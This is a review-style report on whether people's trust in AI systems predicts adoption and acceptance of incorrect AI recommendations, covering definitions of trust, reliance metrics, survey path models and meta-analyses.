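# Trust in AI Systems as a Predictor of Adoption and of Accepting Incorrect Recommendations

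## What trust in AI means and how acceptance of advice is measured

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system in the expectation that it will behave well. A driver who is willing to let the car steer trusts it, as does a patient who would stay at home on a symptom checker's advice, because each stands to lose something if the system errs. Researchers in psychology, engineering and management have studied this willingness for more than two decades. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, counted 1,156 articles that measured it in human subjects. Much of the interest comes from the expectation that people who trust a system will be more likely to adopt it and to follow its recommendations, including incorrect ones.

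Whether trust predicts adoption or acceptance of incorrect recommendations depends a good deal on how researchers define trust and following advice. Some studies measure how strongly people agree with the sentence "I trust the system", while others measure how far people change an answer after seeing the system's. Researchers may report both as measures of trust, though the two can give quite different results for the same person.

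### Accepting vulnerability

Most psychologists start from a definition that three management scholars, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), wrote for relations between colleagues. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, where being vulnerable means having something to lose. The trusting party expects the other to do something important to the trusting party, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not it can monitor or control the other. Mayer and colleagues treat trust as readiness to take a risk, and actually taking it as a further step that depends on how large the risk looks.

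This definition distinguishes trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any double-dealing, so cooperating does not make her vulnerable. A boss who always turns on people who bring him bad news is predictable, but that does not make anyone willing to bring it to him. Similarly, with AI, a clerk may follow a scoring program only because the employer insists, and a chatbot may have a fault so regular that its users know when to ignore it.

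Rousseau and colleagues (1998) define trust as a state of mind in which someone is prepared to be vulnerable because they expect good intentions or good behaviour from another party (cited in Choung, David and Ross, 2022, *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI*). This definition can apply to machines because people can expect a machine to behave well without believing it has good intentions.

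Those expectations rest on beliefs about the other party, which together make up perceived trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues name three such beliefs, which concern ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain. A car owner may trust a mechanic with her brakes because he has repaired them well before, but not with her taxes. Benevolence is wanting to do the trusting person good, as when a friend advises you against a job at her own firm because she thinks you would be unhappy there, even though she would have liked your company. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A shopkeeper shows it by returning overpayments to strangers as readily as to regulars. Someone can have one of these qualities and lack another, since a skilled mechanic may pad the bill and a devoted friend may give hopeless advice. People also differ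 in how readily they trust others before knowing anything about them.

### From people to machines

According to Choung and colleagues, McKnight and colleagues (2011) held that technology lacks volition and moral agency, and replaced each belief about a person with a near equivalent for technology. Lee and See (2004) did something similar for automated systems. Their *Trust in Automation* supplies one of the most cited definitions in the field, which describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

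| Belief about a person | Counterpart for technology (McKnight and colleagues) | Counterpart for automation (Lee and See) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Functionality: the technology can do the task | Performance: how ably and reliably the automation operates |
| Benevolence | Helpfulness: the technology is useful to its users | Purpose: why the designers built it, and what they intended |
| Integrity | Reliability: the technology operates consistently | Process: how well its way of working suits the user's goals |

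Replacing benevolence with helpfulness removes motive from the concept and leaves only usefulness. Only Lee and See's "purpose" still includes intention, which it attributes to the designers. The schemes also classify reliability differently. McKnight and colleagues match it to integrity, while Lee and See treat it as part of performance. A survey respondent who agrees that "the system is reliable" has therefore expressed a belief about its competence under Lee and See's scheme, but about something like its character under McKnight and colleagues'.

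The best vocabulary for describing trust in AI may depend on how human the system seems. Lankton and colleagues (2015) found that for more human-like technologies, a questionnaire about trust in people predicted the relevant outcomes better than one about trust in technology. Choung and colleagues accordingly distinguish functionality trust, which concerns competence, from human-like trust, which combines benevolence and integrity because the two merged in a factor analysis of American survey answers. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), similarly distinguishes performance trust from moral trust. In their account, moral trust includes sincerity, which mattered little for early algorithms but matters more for chatbots with a reputation for stating falsehoods.

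Some philosophers reject the idea that people can trust AI, and one called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". As Everett and colleagues describe the argument, genuine trust requires a trusted party that can act from goodwill or respond to a commitment, and AI systems have no such motives. On this view, people can rely on an AI as they rely on a chair, but calling this trust is a mistake and perhaps a dangerous one.

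Everett and colleagues reply that whether AI can take part in such a relation is a separate question from whether people treat it as though it could. There is evidence that they do. People apply social rules to computers, and in virtual reality they shift their moral judgements towards those of AI avatars much as they do with a group of humans. In one preprint, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon", though a rope or a bridge would have been a harder comparison because people do depend on them. Still, the reply fits the original definition well. Mayer and colleagues required that the trusting party *perceive* the trusted party as acting with volition, and a questionnaire can measure that perception.

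The objection still has some merit as a caution about interpreting survey answers. Someone who agrees that a chatbot acts in their best interest may be attributing goodwill to the program or thinking of the company that sells it. Few scales separate the two. One that does, listed in Everett and colleagues' table of instruments, has a subscale for developers' intentions with the item "The developers are trustworthy".

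### Attitude, act and property

Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act, and trustworthiness is a property of the system. Benk and colleagues give the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. Suppose the program in her hospital misses very few tumours. It then deserves trust, at least for its performance, whatever she thinks of it. If she has never seen the figures, she may believe it is inaccurate, and its perceived trustworthiness will then differ from its actual trustworthiness. She may also trust it completely and still ask a colleague to look at the scan because a mistake could kill the patient, or distrust it and accept its reading anyway because she has forty more scans to read.

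Benk and colleagues call this last case "reliance without trust". Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, state more generally that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also shape the decision. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also separates the two, treating trust as accepting vulnerability and reliance as acting on advice, and notes that people may take advice despite reservations about the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), even people's own ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated only moderately (0.43) with following its advice.

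Schoeffer and colleagues criticize many studies for using "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably and sometimes calling reliance a "behavioral trust measure". If a researcher measures trust by whether people follow advice, the claim that trust predicts following advice is true by definition.

Questionnaires can have a milder form of the same circularity. Several of the scales in Everett and colleagues' table mix beliefs about the system with statements about using it. One includes a "faith" item on which respondents say that, when unsure about a result, "I believe in the AI system rather than myself". Another has a "personal attachment" item, "I like using the system for decision making". People who agree with such statements will probably rely on the system more and use it more, but to some extent they have already reported this in their answers. An item like "I trust the system" avoids the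 overlap but leaves each respondent to decide what trust means.

Trust also varies with the kind of AI. In a global survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite, almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but they trusted healthcare AI more than generative AI or systems for managing staff. A person's rating of AI in general may be a poor predictor of how they will treat a specific program's advice on a given task.

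### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means being able to tell right advice from wrong and acting accordingly. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and warn that trust ratings do not show whether someone has this ability. A user can trust a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them.

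A plain count of accepted advice can hide a lot, as this example shows. An AI answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 70 right. Two users each accept 80 of its answers and choose the alternative for the other 20.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 70 | 63 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 30 | 17 | 24 |
| All answers accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 57% | 80% |
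| Under-reliance (share of right answers rejected) | 10% | 20% |
| Final answers that are right, out of 100 | 76 | 62 |

User A ends up with 76 right answers, counting the 63 she accepted and the 13 errors she caught, which beats the 70 the AI gets alone. User B gets 62 and would have done better to accept everything. He accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, as expected from someone who cannot tell them apart. Schoeffer and colleagues, whose framework this arithmetic follows, show that such a user can never be expected to outperform the AI. They also calculate the range of scores possible at a given level of acceptance. When a user accepts 80 of 100 answers from a system that is right 70 times, the final score can be anywhere from 50, if all 20 rejected answers were right, to 90, if all 20 were wrong.

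Only 70 of the answers are right, so even a user with perfect judgment who accepts 80 must accept at least 10 wrong ones. For this reason, Schoeffer and colleagues also use "over-reliance" for the overall pattern of accepting a larger share of the advice than the share that is right. Both users over-rely to the same degree in that sense, but they differ in the table's percentages, which divide wrong answers accepted by wrong answers given.

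People can also accept advice without being influenced by it. If a user would have given the same wrong answer on her own, the AI did not cause her error. Some researchers therefore measure reliance only when the person and the AI disagree. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the level of reliance as the probability that a decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from the human's. Experimenters usually measure this by asking people for an answer, showing them the AI's, and asking again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible results of a disagreement. Someone who began with the right answer can keep it or switch to the AI's wrong one, and someone who began with a wrong answer can keep it or switch to the AI's right one. Researchers cannot infer reliance when the first answer matches the advice.

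The measured rate of over-reliance depends on the method. Suppose that on 9 of the 17 wrong answers User A accepted, she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. That leaves 21 wrong recommendations on which she started out right, and she switched to the AI's answer on 8 of them. Her over-reliance is 38% by the method based on changed answers and 57% by the simpler count. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the simpler count and ten used the method based on changed answers. The other two tracked whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision. This difference in method alone often makes percentages from different papers impossible to compare.

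Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people asked for an answer before seeing the AI's advice may anchor on that answer, and that in much real work nobody commits to a judgement before the software offers one. The two-step procedure measures the advice's influence more cleanly, but the decisions it studies may be slightly artificial.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, a person can accept advice in part. Researchers then calculate the weight of advice, the distance someone moves towards the advice as a share of the distance they could have moved:

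weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway to it, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is negative if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they move past it. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's online magazine, gives the example of a person who first puts the chance of an event at 25%, hears 50% from an AI, and revises to 75%. The weight is (75 − 25) / (50 − 25) = 2, because the person moved twice the distance between their first estimate and the AI's.

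In an experiment reported in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 participants estimated how likely couples from a speed-dating event were to want a second date, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. Participants overshot the AI's estimate in 8.5% of cases when they never learned what the couples had decided, and in 21.3% when they found out after each round. This feedback also doubled the share of people who moved away from the advice, from 3.2% to 6.6%. An average would hide much of this, since one person with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of 0 average to 1, the same as two people who took the advice exactly as given.

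The formula also becomes unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because the denominator approaches zero. If the two are equal, it can't measure acceptance, just as a yes-or-no question can't when the person's first answer matches the advice. Ahn and colleagues excluded every case in which the first estimate and the advice differed by less than 15 percentage points.

The formula does not take into account whether the advice is correct. Ahn and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it separates a person's behaviour from the accuracy of the AI, and they call the result "behavioral trust". In this report's terms, it is a measure of reliance. They also use "overtrust" to mean a weight above 1, while other authors use it to mean accepting wrong advice. By Ahn and colleagues' definition, the person who went from 25% to 75% overtrusted the AI even if the couple did go on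 a second date. To learn about over-reliance from weights of advice, a researcher has to compare the weight people give to good advice with the weight they give to bad advice.

### Two predictions

The two predictions are that people who trust an AI system more are more likely to adopt it, meaning they start or keep using it, and more likely to accept its wrong advice. Many studies of adoption measure only whether people intend to use the system.

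People who trust an AI system may use it more and follow its advice more often without accepting more wrong recommendations, if they can still spot errors. Suppose a sceptic consults an AI that is right 70 times in 100, and she accepts 42 of its right answers and 15 of its wrong ones. Over the following months she comes to trust it, and of every 100 answers she now accepts 63 right ones but still only 15 wrong ones. Her total acceptance has risen from 57 to 78 and her under-reliance has fallen from 40% to 10%, while her over-reliance has stayed at 50%.

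Inferring over-reliance from trust requires a further assumption, such as that the user cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Such a user accepts both at the same rate, so if their overall acceptance rises from 60% to 80%, their over-reliance, the share of incorrect advice they accept, also rises from 60% to 80%. Yet by the formula that Schoeffer and colleagues derive, the user's expected score also rises, from 54 to 62 out of 100, because the AI is right more often than not.

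Alternatively, trust may make people check advice less carefully. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and overlook evidence against them, would work this way, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier work in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable regardless of whether one can monitor the other party. This leaves open whether people who can monitor will stop doing so, which only experiments that include wrong advice can determine.

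A correlation between trust and over-reliance would not show that trust causes over-reliance. A lack of confidence in their own judgement may lead someone both to trust an AI and to accept its mistakes. The results of relying on a system can also change a person's attitude towards it. In the speed-dating experiment, participants who had followed the AI and then learned that their own first guess was better gave its advice less weight in later rounds. To show that trust is the cause, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the quality of the advice the same.

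Greater adoption increases the number of mistakes a user accepts, even if her judgement stays the same. If a system gets 30% of questions wrong and she accepts half of its wrong answers, she accepts 15 errors in 100 questions. If trust leads her to ask 200 questions instead, she accepts 30 errors, but her rate of over-reliance is unchanged. A laboratory experiment that gives every participant the same number of questions cannot detect this effect.

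## Two American surveys linking trust to the intention to use AI

Most research on whether trust leads people to adopt AI relies on questionnaires. Respondents rate how much they trust a system, rate it in other respects, and say whether they intend to use it. The researchers then calculate how well the ratings predict the intention. Choung and colleagues ran two such surveys in the United States, one in late 2020 and one in April 2021. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, so the respondents were thinking of Siri, Alexa and smart devices.

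### The technology acceptance model

Both surveys use the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989 to explain why people take up some computer systems and ignore others. In the original model, people's intention to use a technology depends on its perceived usefulness, the belief that it would help them get things done faster or better, and its perceived ease of use, the belief that using it would take little effort. Ease of use also contributes to usefulness, since a program that takes a week to learn saves less time. Later versions add attitude, meaning how much a person likes the idea of using the technology overall, as a step between the two beliefs and the intention.

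The original model leaves out risk. Someone may find a voice assistant useful and easy to use and still not want a microphone in the bedroom. Researchers have therefore added trust to the model, first for online shopping and banking and later for AI. In Choung and colleagues' version, people who find a technology easy to use trust it more, and people who trust it find it more useful and have a better attitude towards it. Perceived usefulness and a better attitude then raise their intention to use it.

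They did not include a direct effect of trust on intention in their model, because earlier studies had found that trust affected intention mainly through the other beliefs. Beldad and Hegner (2018), for instance, found that trust in a fitness app did not directly affect German users' willingness to keep using it, but did affect how useful they thought it was.

### Study 1: students and voice assistants

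Between October and December 2020, Choung and colleagues surveyed 312 undergraduates at a large Midwestern university, who received extra credit for taking part. Because 96% had already used a voice assistant, "adoption" meant continuing to use one for nearly all of them. They rated each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The usefulness items covered speed, performance and productivity. The attitude items included "Using AI virtual assistants is a good idea", and the intention items asked whether respondents intended to use an assistant or continue using one.

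The researchers wrote four trust items themselves. One was about whether assistants offer information and service in the user's best interest, two were about whether the user's personal data and privacy are safe, and the last was about whether the authorities have effective control over the companies that provide the service. None was about whether the assistant gives correct answers. Trust in this study is therefore closer to confidence in data protection and regulation than to confidence in a machine's competence, and much of it concerns companies and governments. The students' average trust score was 3.03, almost exactly the midpoint, while their average score for intention to keep using assistants was 3.77.

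Choung and colleagues analysed the answers with a path analysis, which is a set of regressions estimated together. The researcher decides which variables influence which, and the analysis estimates the strength of each link. In Study 1, the coefficient from trust to usefulness was 0.39, meaning that among students who found assistants equally easy to use, those who scored one unit higher on trust scored 0.39 units higher on usefulness, on average. The main coefficients from both studies are as follows.

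| Link | Study 1: trust | Study 2: human-like trust | Study 2: functionality trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use → trust | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Trust → usefulness | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Trust → attitude | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Usefulness → attitude | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Usefulness → intention | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Attitude → intention | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Total effect of trust on intention | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

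A total effect is the sum of the strengths of all the routes from one variable to another, and the strength of each route is the product of the strengths of its links. In Study 1, for example, usefulness is linked to intention by two routes. The direct link contributes 0.20, and the route through attitude contributes 0.42 × 0.62 = 0.26, which gives the reported total of 0.46.

Trust has no direct link to intention, but it has three indirect ones:

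- through usefulness: 0.39 × 0.20 = 0.08
- through attitude: 0.23 × 0.62 = 0.14
- through usefulness and then attitude: 0.39 × 0.42 × 0.62 = 0.10

These add up to 0.32. The published table gives 0.03 for the last route, which must be a misprint because it falls outside its own confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.16. Ease of use had the largest total effect, at 0.63.

The students' answers support leaving out the direct link from trust to intention. The model included every other possible link between its five variables, so the test of its fit was in effect a test of this omission, and it showed no sign of a problem (p = 0.58). Among students who found an assistant equally easy to use and equally useful, and had the same attitude towards it, knowing how much each trusted it would hardly have helped to predict who intended to use it.

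It is a little odd that trust predicted usefulness in this study, because believing that the government keeps technology companies in check does not obviously make a voice assistant more useful. Perhaps students who worried about their privacy avoided the features that would have helped them most. But some people may give favourable answers to any question about a product they like, which would produce the same correlation.

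### Study 2: two kinds of trust

For Study 2, Choung and colleagues recruited 640 adults from an online panel, with quotas for gender, age and race based on the US census. Their average age was 46. The questions were now about "smart technologies" in general, and the researchers replaced the four trust items with eleven new ones that covered Mayer and colleagues' three beliefs, about benevolence, integrity and competence.

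They then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that people tend to answer alike, and found two groups instead of the theory's three. One, human-like trust, contained all six benevolence and integrity items, such as "Smart technologies care about our well-being" and "Smart technologies are truthful in their dealings". The other, functionality trust, contained the five competence items, such as "Smart technologies work well". The item about keeping commitments and delivering on promises fitted its group least well. It belonged mainly with human-like trust but leaned towards functionality, which makes sense because a device that delivers on its promises also works. The two items on being reliable and dependable clearly grouped with competence, as in Lee and See's scheme rather than McKnight and colleagues'.

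The respondents may have merged benevolence with integrity because they had little reason to separate them. Most people know a friend who is kind but dishonest, but few have had the chance to see a device such as a thermostat that way. Scores on the two kinds of trust that did emerge correlated at 0.75, so people who thought smart technologies worked well also tended to think they had good intentions.

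Choung and colleagues used a separate path model for each kind of trust. The total effect on intention was 0.36 for human-like trust and 0.42 for functionality trust. They concluded that functionality matters more, although the overall pattern was much the same. Both models fit less well than in Study 1 (p = 0.03 for each), which the researchers attribute to the larger sample.

The difference between 0.36 and 0.42 is hard to interpret, partly because of the units. The paper describes its coefficients as standardized, meaning measured in standard deviations, but they appear to be in points on the answer scale. Ease of use is the only predictor of trust in these models, so its standardized coefficient would equal its correlation with trust, but the coefficients are 0.56 and 0.51 and the correlations are 0.51 and 0.54. Converted to standardized units using the published standard deviations,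 the total effects are about 0.35 and 0.37.

Running separate models causes a larger problem. Since the two kinds of trust overlap so much, each can take credit for the other's effect when it is in a model alone. The published correlations allow a rough version of the missing comparison. Human-like trust correlates with intention at 0.57 and functionality trust at 0.65. With both in the same regression, the standardized coefficients are:

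human-like trust: (0.57 − 0.75 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.19

functionality trust: (0.65 − 0.75 × 0.57) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.51

Adding ease of use as a third predictor reduces them to about 0.09 and 0.36. So among people who rate a technology's competence equally, those who believe it is caring and honest have only a slightly stronger intention to use it. The advantage of functionality trust is clearer here than in the published totals.

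### Both kinds of trust in one model

Pitts and Motamedi (2025), in *Understanding human-AI trust in education*, included both kinds of trust in one model for chatbots. In autumn 2024, they showed 229 undergraduates at the University of Florida a short video about ChatGPT and then surveyed them. They expected human-like trust to be the stronger predictor throughout, because students talk to a chatbot much as they would to a tutor. Their categories differ somewhat from Choung and colleagues'. Their human-like trust includes ability, benevolence and integrity, and their "system-like" trust consists of functionality, helpfulness and reliability.

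| Outcome | Human-like trust | System-like trust |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to use the chatbot | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.71 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Enjoyment | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Willingness to depend on the chatbot | 0.54 | 0.38 |

Human-like trust added almost nothing to the prediction of intention to use the chatbot, as the rough calculation from Choung and colleagues' data would suggest. It was the stronger predictor only of willingness to depend on the chatbot. That outcome is closer to the definition of trust as accepting vulnerability, so beliefs about an AI's character may matter more for how much people rely on it than for whether they use it at all.

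However, the exact contribution of each kind of trust is uncertain. Human-like and system-like trust correlated at 0.82 in this sample, and the questionnaire failed a standard test of whether two scales measure different things. A regression therefore has little information to separate their contributions, and another sample of 229 students could well give a different result. Pitts and Motamedi leave open whether trust in AI is one thing or two that work together.

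### Whether the two-factor structure held

The largest study of how trust in generative AI divides found four factors. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, began with 72 statements from existing questionnaires and from interviews, and cut them to 22 after surveying 1,546 people in China and the United States. Another 1,426 people then answered the shorter version, and the same four factors fitted their answers well. The factors were competence trust; benevolence and integrity, which again merged into one; perceived risk, with items such as "The AI is deceptive"; and affective trust, with items such as "AI is my close friend".

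The division that Choung and colleagues found therefore appeared again, with two additions that would have made little sense for smart devices in 2021. "The AI is reliable" was again grouped with competence. But the items under the shared label were different. Several of the benevolence and integrity items in Sun and colleagues' scale are about confiding in an AI, for example whether it would keep a person's concerns to itself or think their worries silly. Someone could agree with those items and still doubt that the system is truthful.

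*When Generative AI Meets Abuse* (2025), a survey of 318 generative AI users, reused Choung and colleagues' benevolence and integrity items and reported that ability, benevolence and integrity each formed a separate factor. This is weak evidence against the two-factor structure because the researchers had set the number of factors in the analysis to thirteen, one for each of their scales.

When that survey's model included all three beliefs, benevolence (0.24) and integrity (0.21) predicted acceptance of generative AI better than ability did (0.10). Choung and colleagues' data suggest the opposite, as do Pitts and Motamedi's. The survey's sample may partly explain the difference. Participants earned money for recruiting acquaintances, and the researchers acknowledge that people who distrust generative AI were probably less likely to take part.

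### Whether trust comes first

All these results depend on how the researchers ordered the variables. Choung and colleagues acknowledge that their models rest on correlations and "cannot guarantee causal effects" of trust on acceptance. They put trust before usefulness because earlier research had done so, and they mention a study by Shin (2020) in which the reverse order also fitted the data. Respondents who had used an assistant for years without trouble may well have trusted it because it was useful.

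In Study 1, reversing the arrow between trust and usefulness produces a model that implies exactly the same correlations and so fits the answers equally well. The same is true if attitude is also placed before trust. However, the total effect of trust on intention differs greatly among the three models.

| Assumed order | Total effect of trust on intention in Study 1 |
|---|---|
| Trust comes before usefulness and attitude | 0.32 |
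| Usefulness comes before trust, and trust before attitude | 0.14 |
| Usefulness and attitude both come before trust | 0 |

In the last case, people who find an assistant useful and like using it come to trust it and also intend to keep using it, but their trust doesn't affect that intention. The surveys cannot show which causal order is right, but an experiment that made an AI seem more caring or honest could.

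Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2023) chose a different order in *Examining Trust and Willingness to Accept AI Recommendation Systems*, placing attitude before trust. They surveyed 313 people with experience of investing in shares and found a coefficient of 0.34 from attitude to trust and 0.54 from trust to willingness to accept AI recommendations. One of their attitude items was whether using such a system is "a good idea". Choung and colleagues used almost the same words to measure something they took to be a result of trust.

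*Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support* (2025) is a survey of people's views on using chatbots to cope with social anxiety. It reports that trust rose with willingness to use the chatbots, but the correlation was only 0.30. Many people may be willing to try a chatbot for mental health support without trusting it much, or may trust it reasonably well but not want to use it.

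Ease of use may matter less to trust than it did in 2021. In *What Needs Attention?* (2025), a survey of software developers about generative AI tools, the link from ease of use to trust was 0.02 and not significant, compared with 0.39 to 0.56 in Choung and colleagues' models. Typing a request in plain English is easy with any of these tools, so ease of use probably gives developers little reason to trust one over another. Trust still predicted the developers' intention to use the tools, with a coefficient of 0.49. The model included a direct link from trust to intention, whereas Choung and colleagues assumed that trust affects intention only through other beliefs.

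### Pooled results

Trust and intention are also positively correlated in meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 65 articles on chatbots, voice assistants and similar systems, with 44,803 participants. Trust correlated with the intention to use these systems at 0.41. The corresponding correlation was 0.40 in Choung and colleagues' Study 1, and the correlations in their Study 2 were higher.

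The pooled figure combines studies with very different results. Zhang and colleagues cite one that found a strong link and another that found none, and they attribute much of the variation to users' cultural background and to what the assistant was for. The figure is also less exact than it looks, because where an article gave only a path coefficient, they converted it to a correlation, multiplying a positive coefficient by 0.98 and adding 0.05. But a path coefficient depends on which other variables are in the model. The data from Study 1, for example, would give a coefficient of about zero for a direct link from trust to intention, although the correlation was 0.40.

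Samaniego Cho, Hainselin and colleagues (2026) combined 40 studies with 36,403 participants in *The Role of Trust and Attitudes in the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, and fitted a path model to the pooled correlations. The coefficient from trust to intention was 0.43, about the same as the 0.40 from attitude to intention. They treated usefulness as a cause of trust, as Zhang and colleagues do, and estimated that link at 0.75. Choung and colleagues use the opposite order. The studies broadly agree on the size of the association between trust and intention, but agree much less on whether trust comes before or after usefulness.

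Two meta-analyses of generative AI cover trust in less depth. Santini, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the drivers of ChatGPT adoption*, pooled 30 studies with more than 14,000 respondents in 16 countries. They used "device credibility", the extent to which people see a system's output as trustworthy and accurate, rather than trust in general. This is close to functionality trust. Device credibility predicted both usefulness and ease of use. They placed it before both in their model, which is closer to Choung and colleagues' model in this respect. They could not pool results on AI anxiety, transparency or how human the system seems, because too few studies had measured them.

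*Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) covers 119 surveys, all published in 2026. Attitude predicted intention at 0.58, usefulness at 0.33 and ease of use at 0.21, so the basic technology acceptance model still works for generative AI on average. But the studies differed so much that for four of the six links examined, the range of effects to expect in a new setting included zero. The paper's summary lists no result for trust. However, if links that researchers have studied for decades vary this much between universities, a single coefficient for trust, such as Choung and colleagues' 0.32, is unlikely to hold for products other than voice assistants.

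Choung and colleagues also measured only people's intentions, which predict use imperfectly. In the same 2026 meta-analysis, the coefficient for intention as a predictor of use was 0.52. Sun and colleagues came closer to measuring adoption by asking respondents how often they used popular generative AI tools each day, and trust correlated with the answers at 0.44. These answers were respondents' own estimates rather than records of use, and frequent use may have built the trust.

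## Whether trust predicts actual use

People may intend to use an AI system but never do so, or may have little wish to use one but have to for their job. Path models of intention therefore do not show whether trust predicts actual use. Researchers have studied this question through large surveys of trust and use, and through experiments that record when people delegate a decision to an AI.

### Trust and use in 47 countries

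*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the global survey that Everett and colleagues cite. The University of Melbourne team, funded by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They recruited about a thousand people in each country, chosen to match its population in age, gender and region. To measure trust, they asked how willing respondents were to rely on an AI system's output and share information with it.

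Overall, 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Yet 66% said they deliberately used AI tools at least every few months. So at least 20% of respondents, or about three in ten of these regular users, used AI without being willing to trust it.

This gap is real, but the people who were neither willing nor unwilling to trust AI could account for almost all of it, so the percentages alone don't show that many people use AI they actively distrust. The size of the gap also depends on what counts as regular use. Only 38% used AI at least weekly, fewer than the 46% who were willing to trust it.

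The questions about trust and use also differed in scope. Gillespie and colleagues asked each respondent about trust in one of four kinds of AI, chosen at random: generative AI, healthcare AI, AI for hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The question about use covered any AI tool. Someone who used a chatbot might therefore have been asked only about trust in hiring AI, which few chatbot users have ever used. But this mismatch doesn't explain the gap, because only 44% were willing to trust generative AI, which most respondents probably had in mind when they answered the question about use.

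Trust and use were still correlated. In countries that the International Monetary Fund classes as emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Finland had the lowest trust, at 25%, but 55% of Finns used AI regularly. Across individuals, trust correlated with use at 0.48, close to the 0.44 that Sun and colleagues found for generative AI. Differences in trust therefore account statistically for about 23% of the variation in use (0.48²).

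Trust correlated more strongly, at 0.70, with how far people accepted and approved of AI. Approval is an attitude, like trust, and people can approve of a tool they have no need to use. Use also depends on their work, their employer and what is installed on their phone.

### Why people use AI without trusting it

One reason people use AI without trusting it is convenience. Among employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools, which anyone can operate by typing an ordinary sentence. Much of this use also involves little risk. Someone who asks a chatbot for birthday party ideas loses nothing if the ideas are bad, and a programmer who tests every line of generated code limits the harm an error can do. People need trust, as Mayer and colleagues define it, when they make themselves vulnerable, and they can often use AI without doing so.

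People may also trust AI in one respect and not in another. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 65% believed AI systems were technically able, but only 52% believed they were safe and ethically sound. A person who doubts a company will protect her data may still use its chatbot because it writes good letters. This fits the earlier finding that beliefs about competence predict the intention to use AI better than beliefs about character do.

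Employers can make trust matter less. Among employees of organizations that used AI, 54% in advanced economies and 73% in emerging ones said their organization encouraged people to use it. Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, and 43% said they sometimes or often could not complete their work without it. People can also use AI without knowing it. Nine in ten respondents used social media, but 47% did not know it relied on AI. Gillespie and colleagues left such use out of the 66%.

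Distrust also seems to explain little of the non-use. Of the 27% of employees who never used AI at work, 58% said it was not helpful or required for their job, while 12% (about 3% of all employees) said they did not trust it. The true share who distrust AI may be higher, because another 19% of non-users preferred to work without it, and distrust may be one of their reasons.

Two-thirds of employees in the survey (66%) also said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating it, 24% only rarely and 42% sometimes or more often. Over half (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Unchecked reliance is not necessarily over-reliance, since the unchecked output may have been right. It also does not have to come from trust. Employees who felt more strain at work reported more careless use (a correlation of 0.31), and someone on a tight deadline may skip the check regardless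 of how much they trust the program.

### Use rose while trust fell

In 17 of the countries, the researchers had asked some of the same questions in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT.

| Average across 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work, even rarely | 54% | 67% |

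Growing trust cannot explain the growth in use over these two years, because trust did not grow. This is compatible with the positive correlation between trust and use among individuals. When a free chatbot becomes available to everyone, people who trust AI and people who distrust it may both use it more, with those who trust it still using it most.

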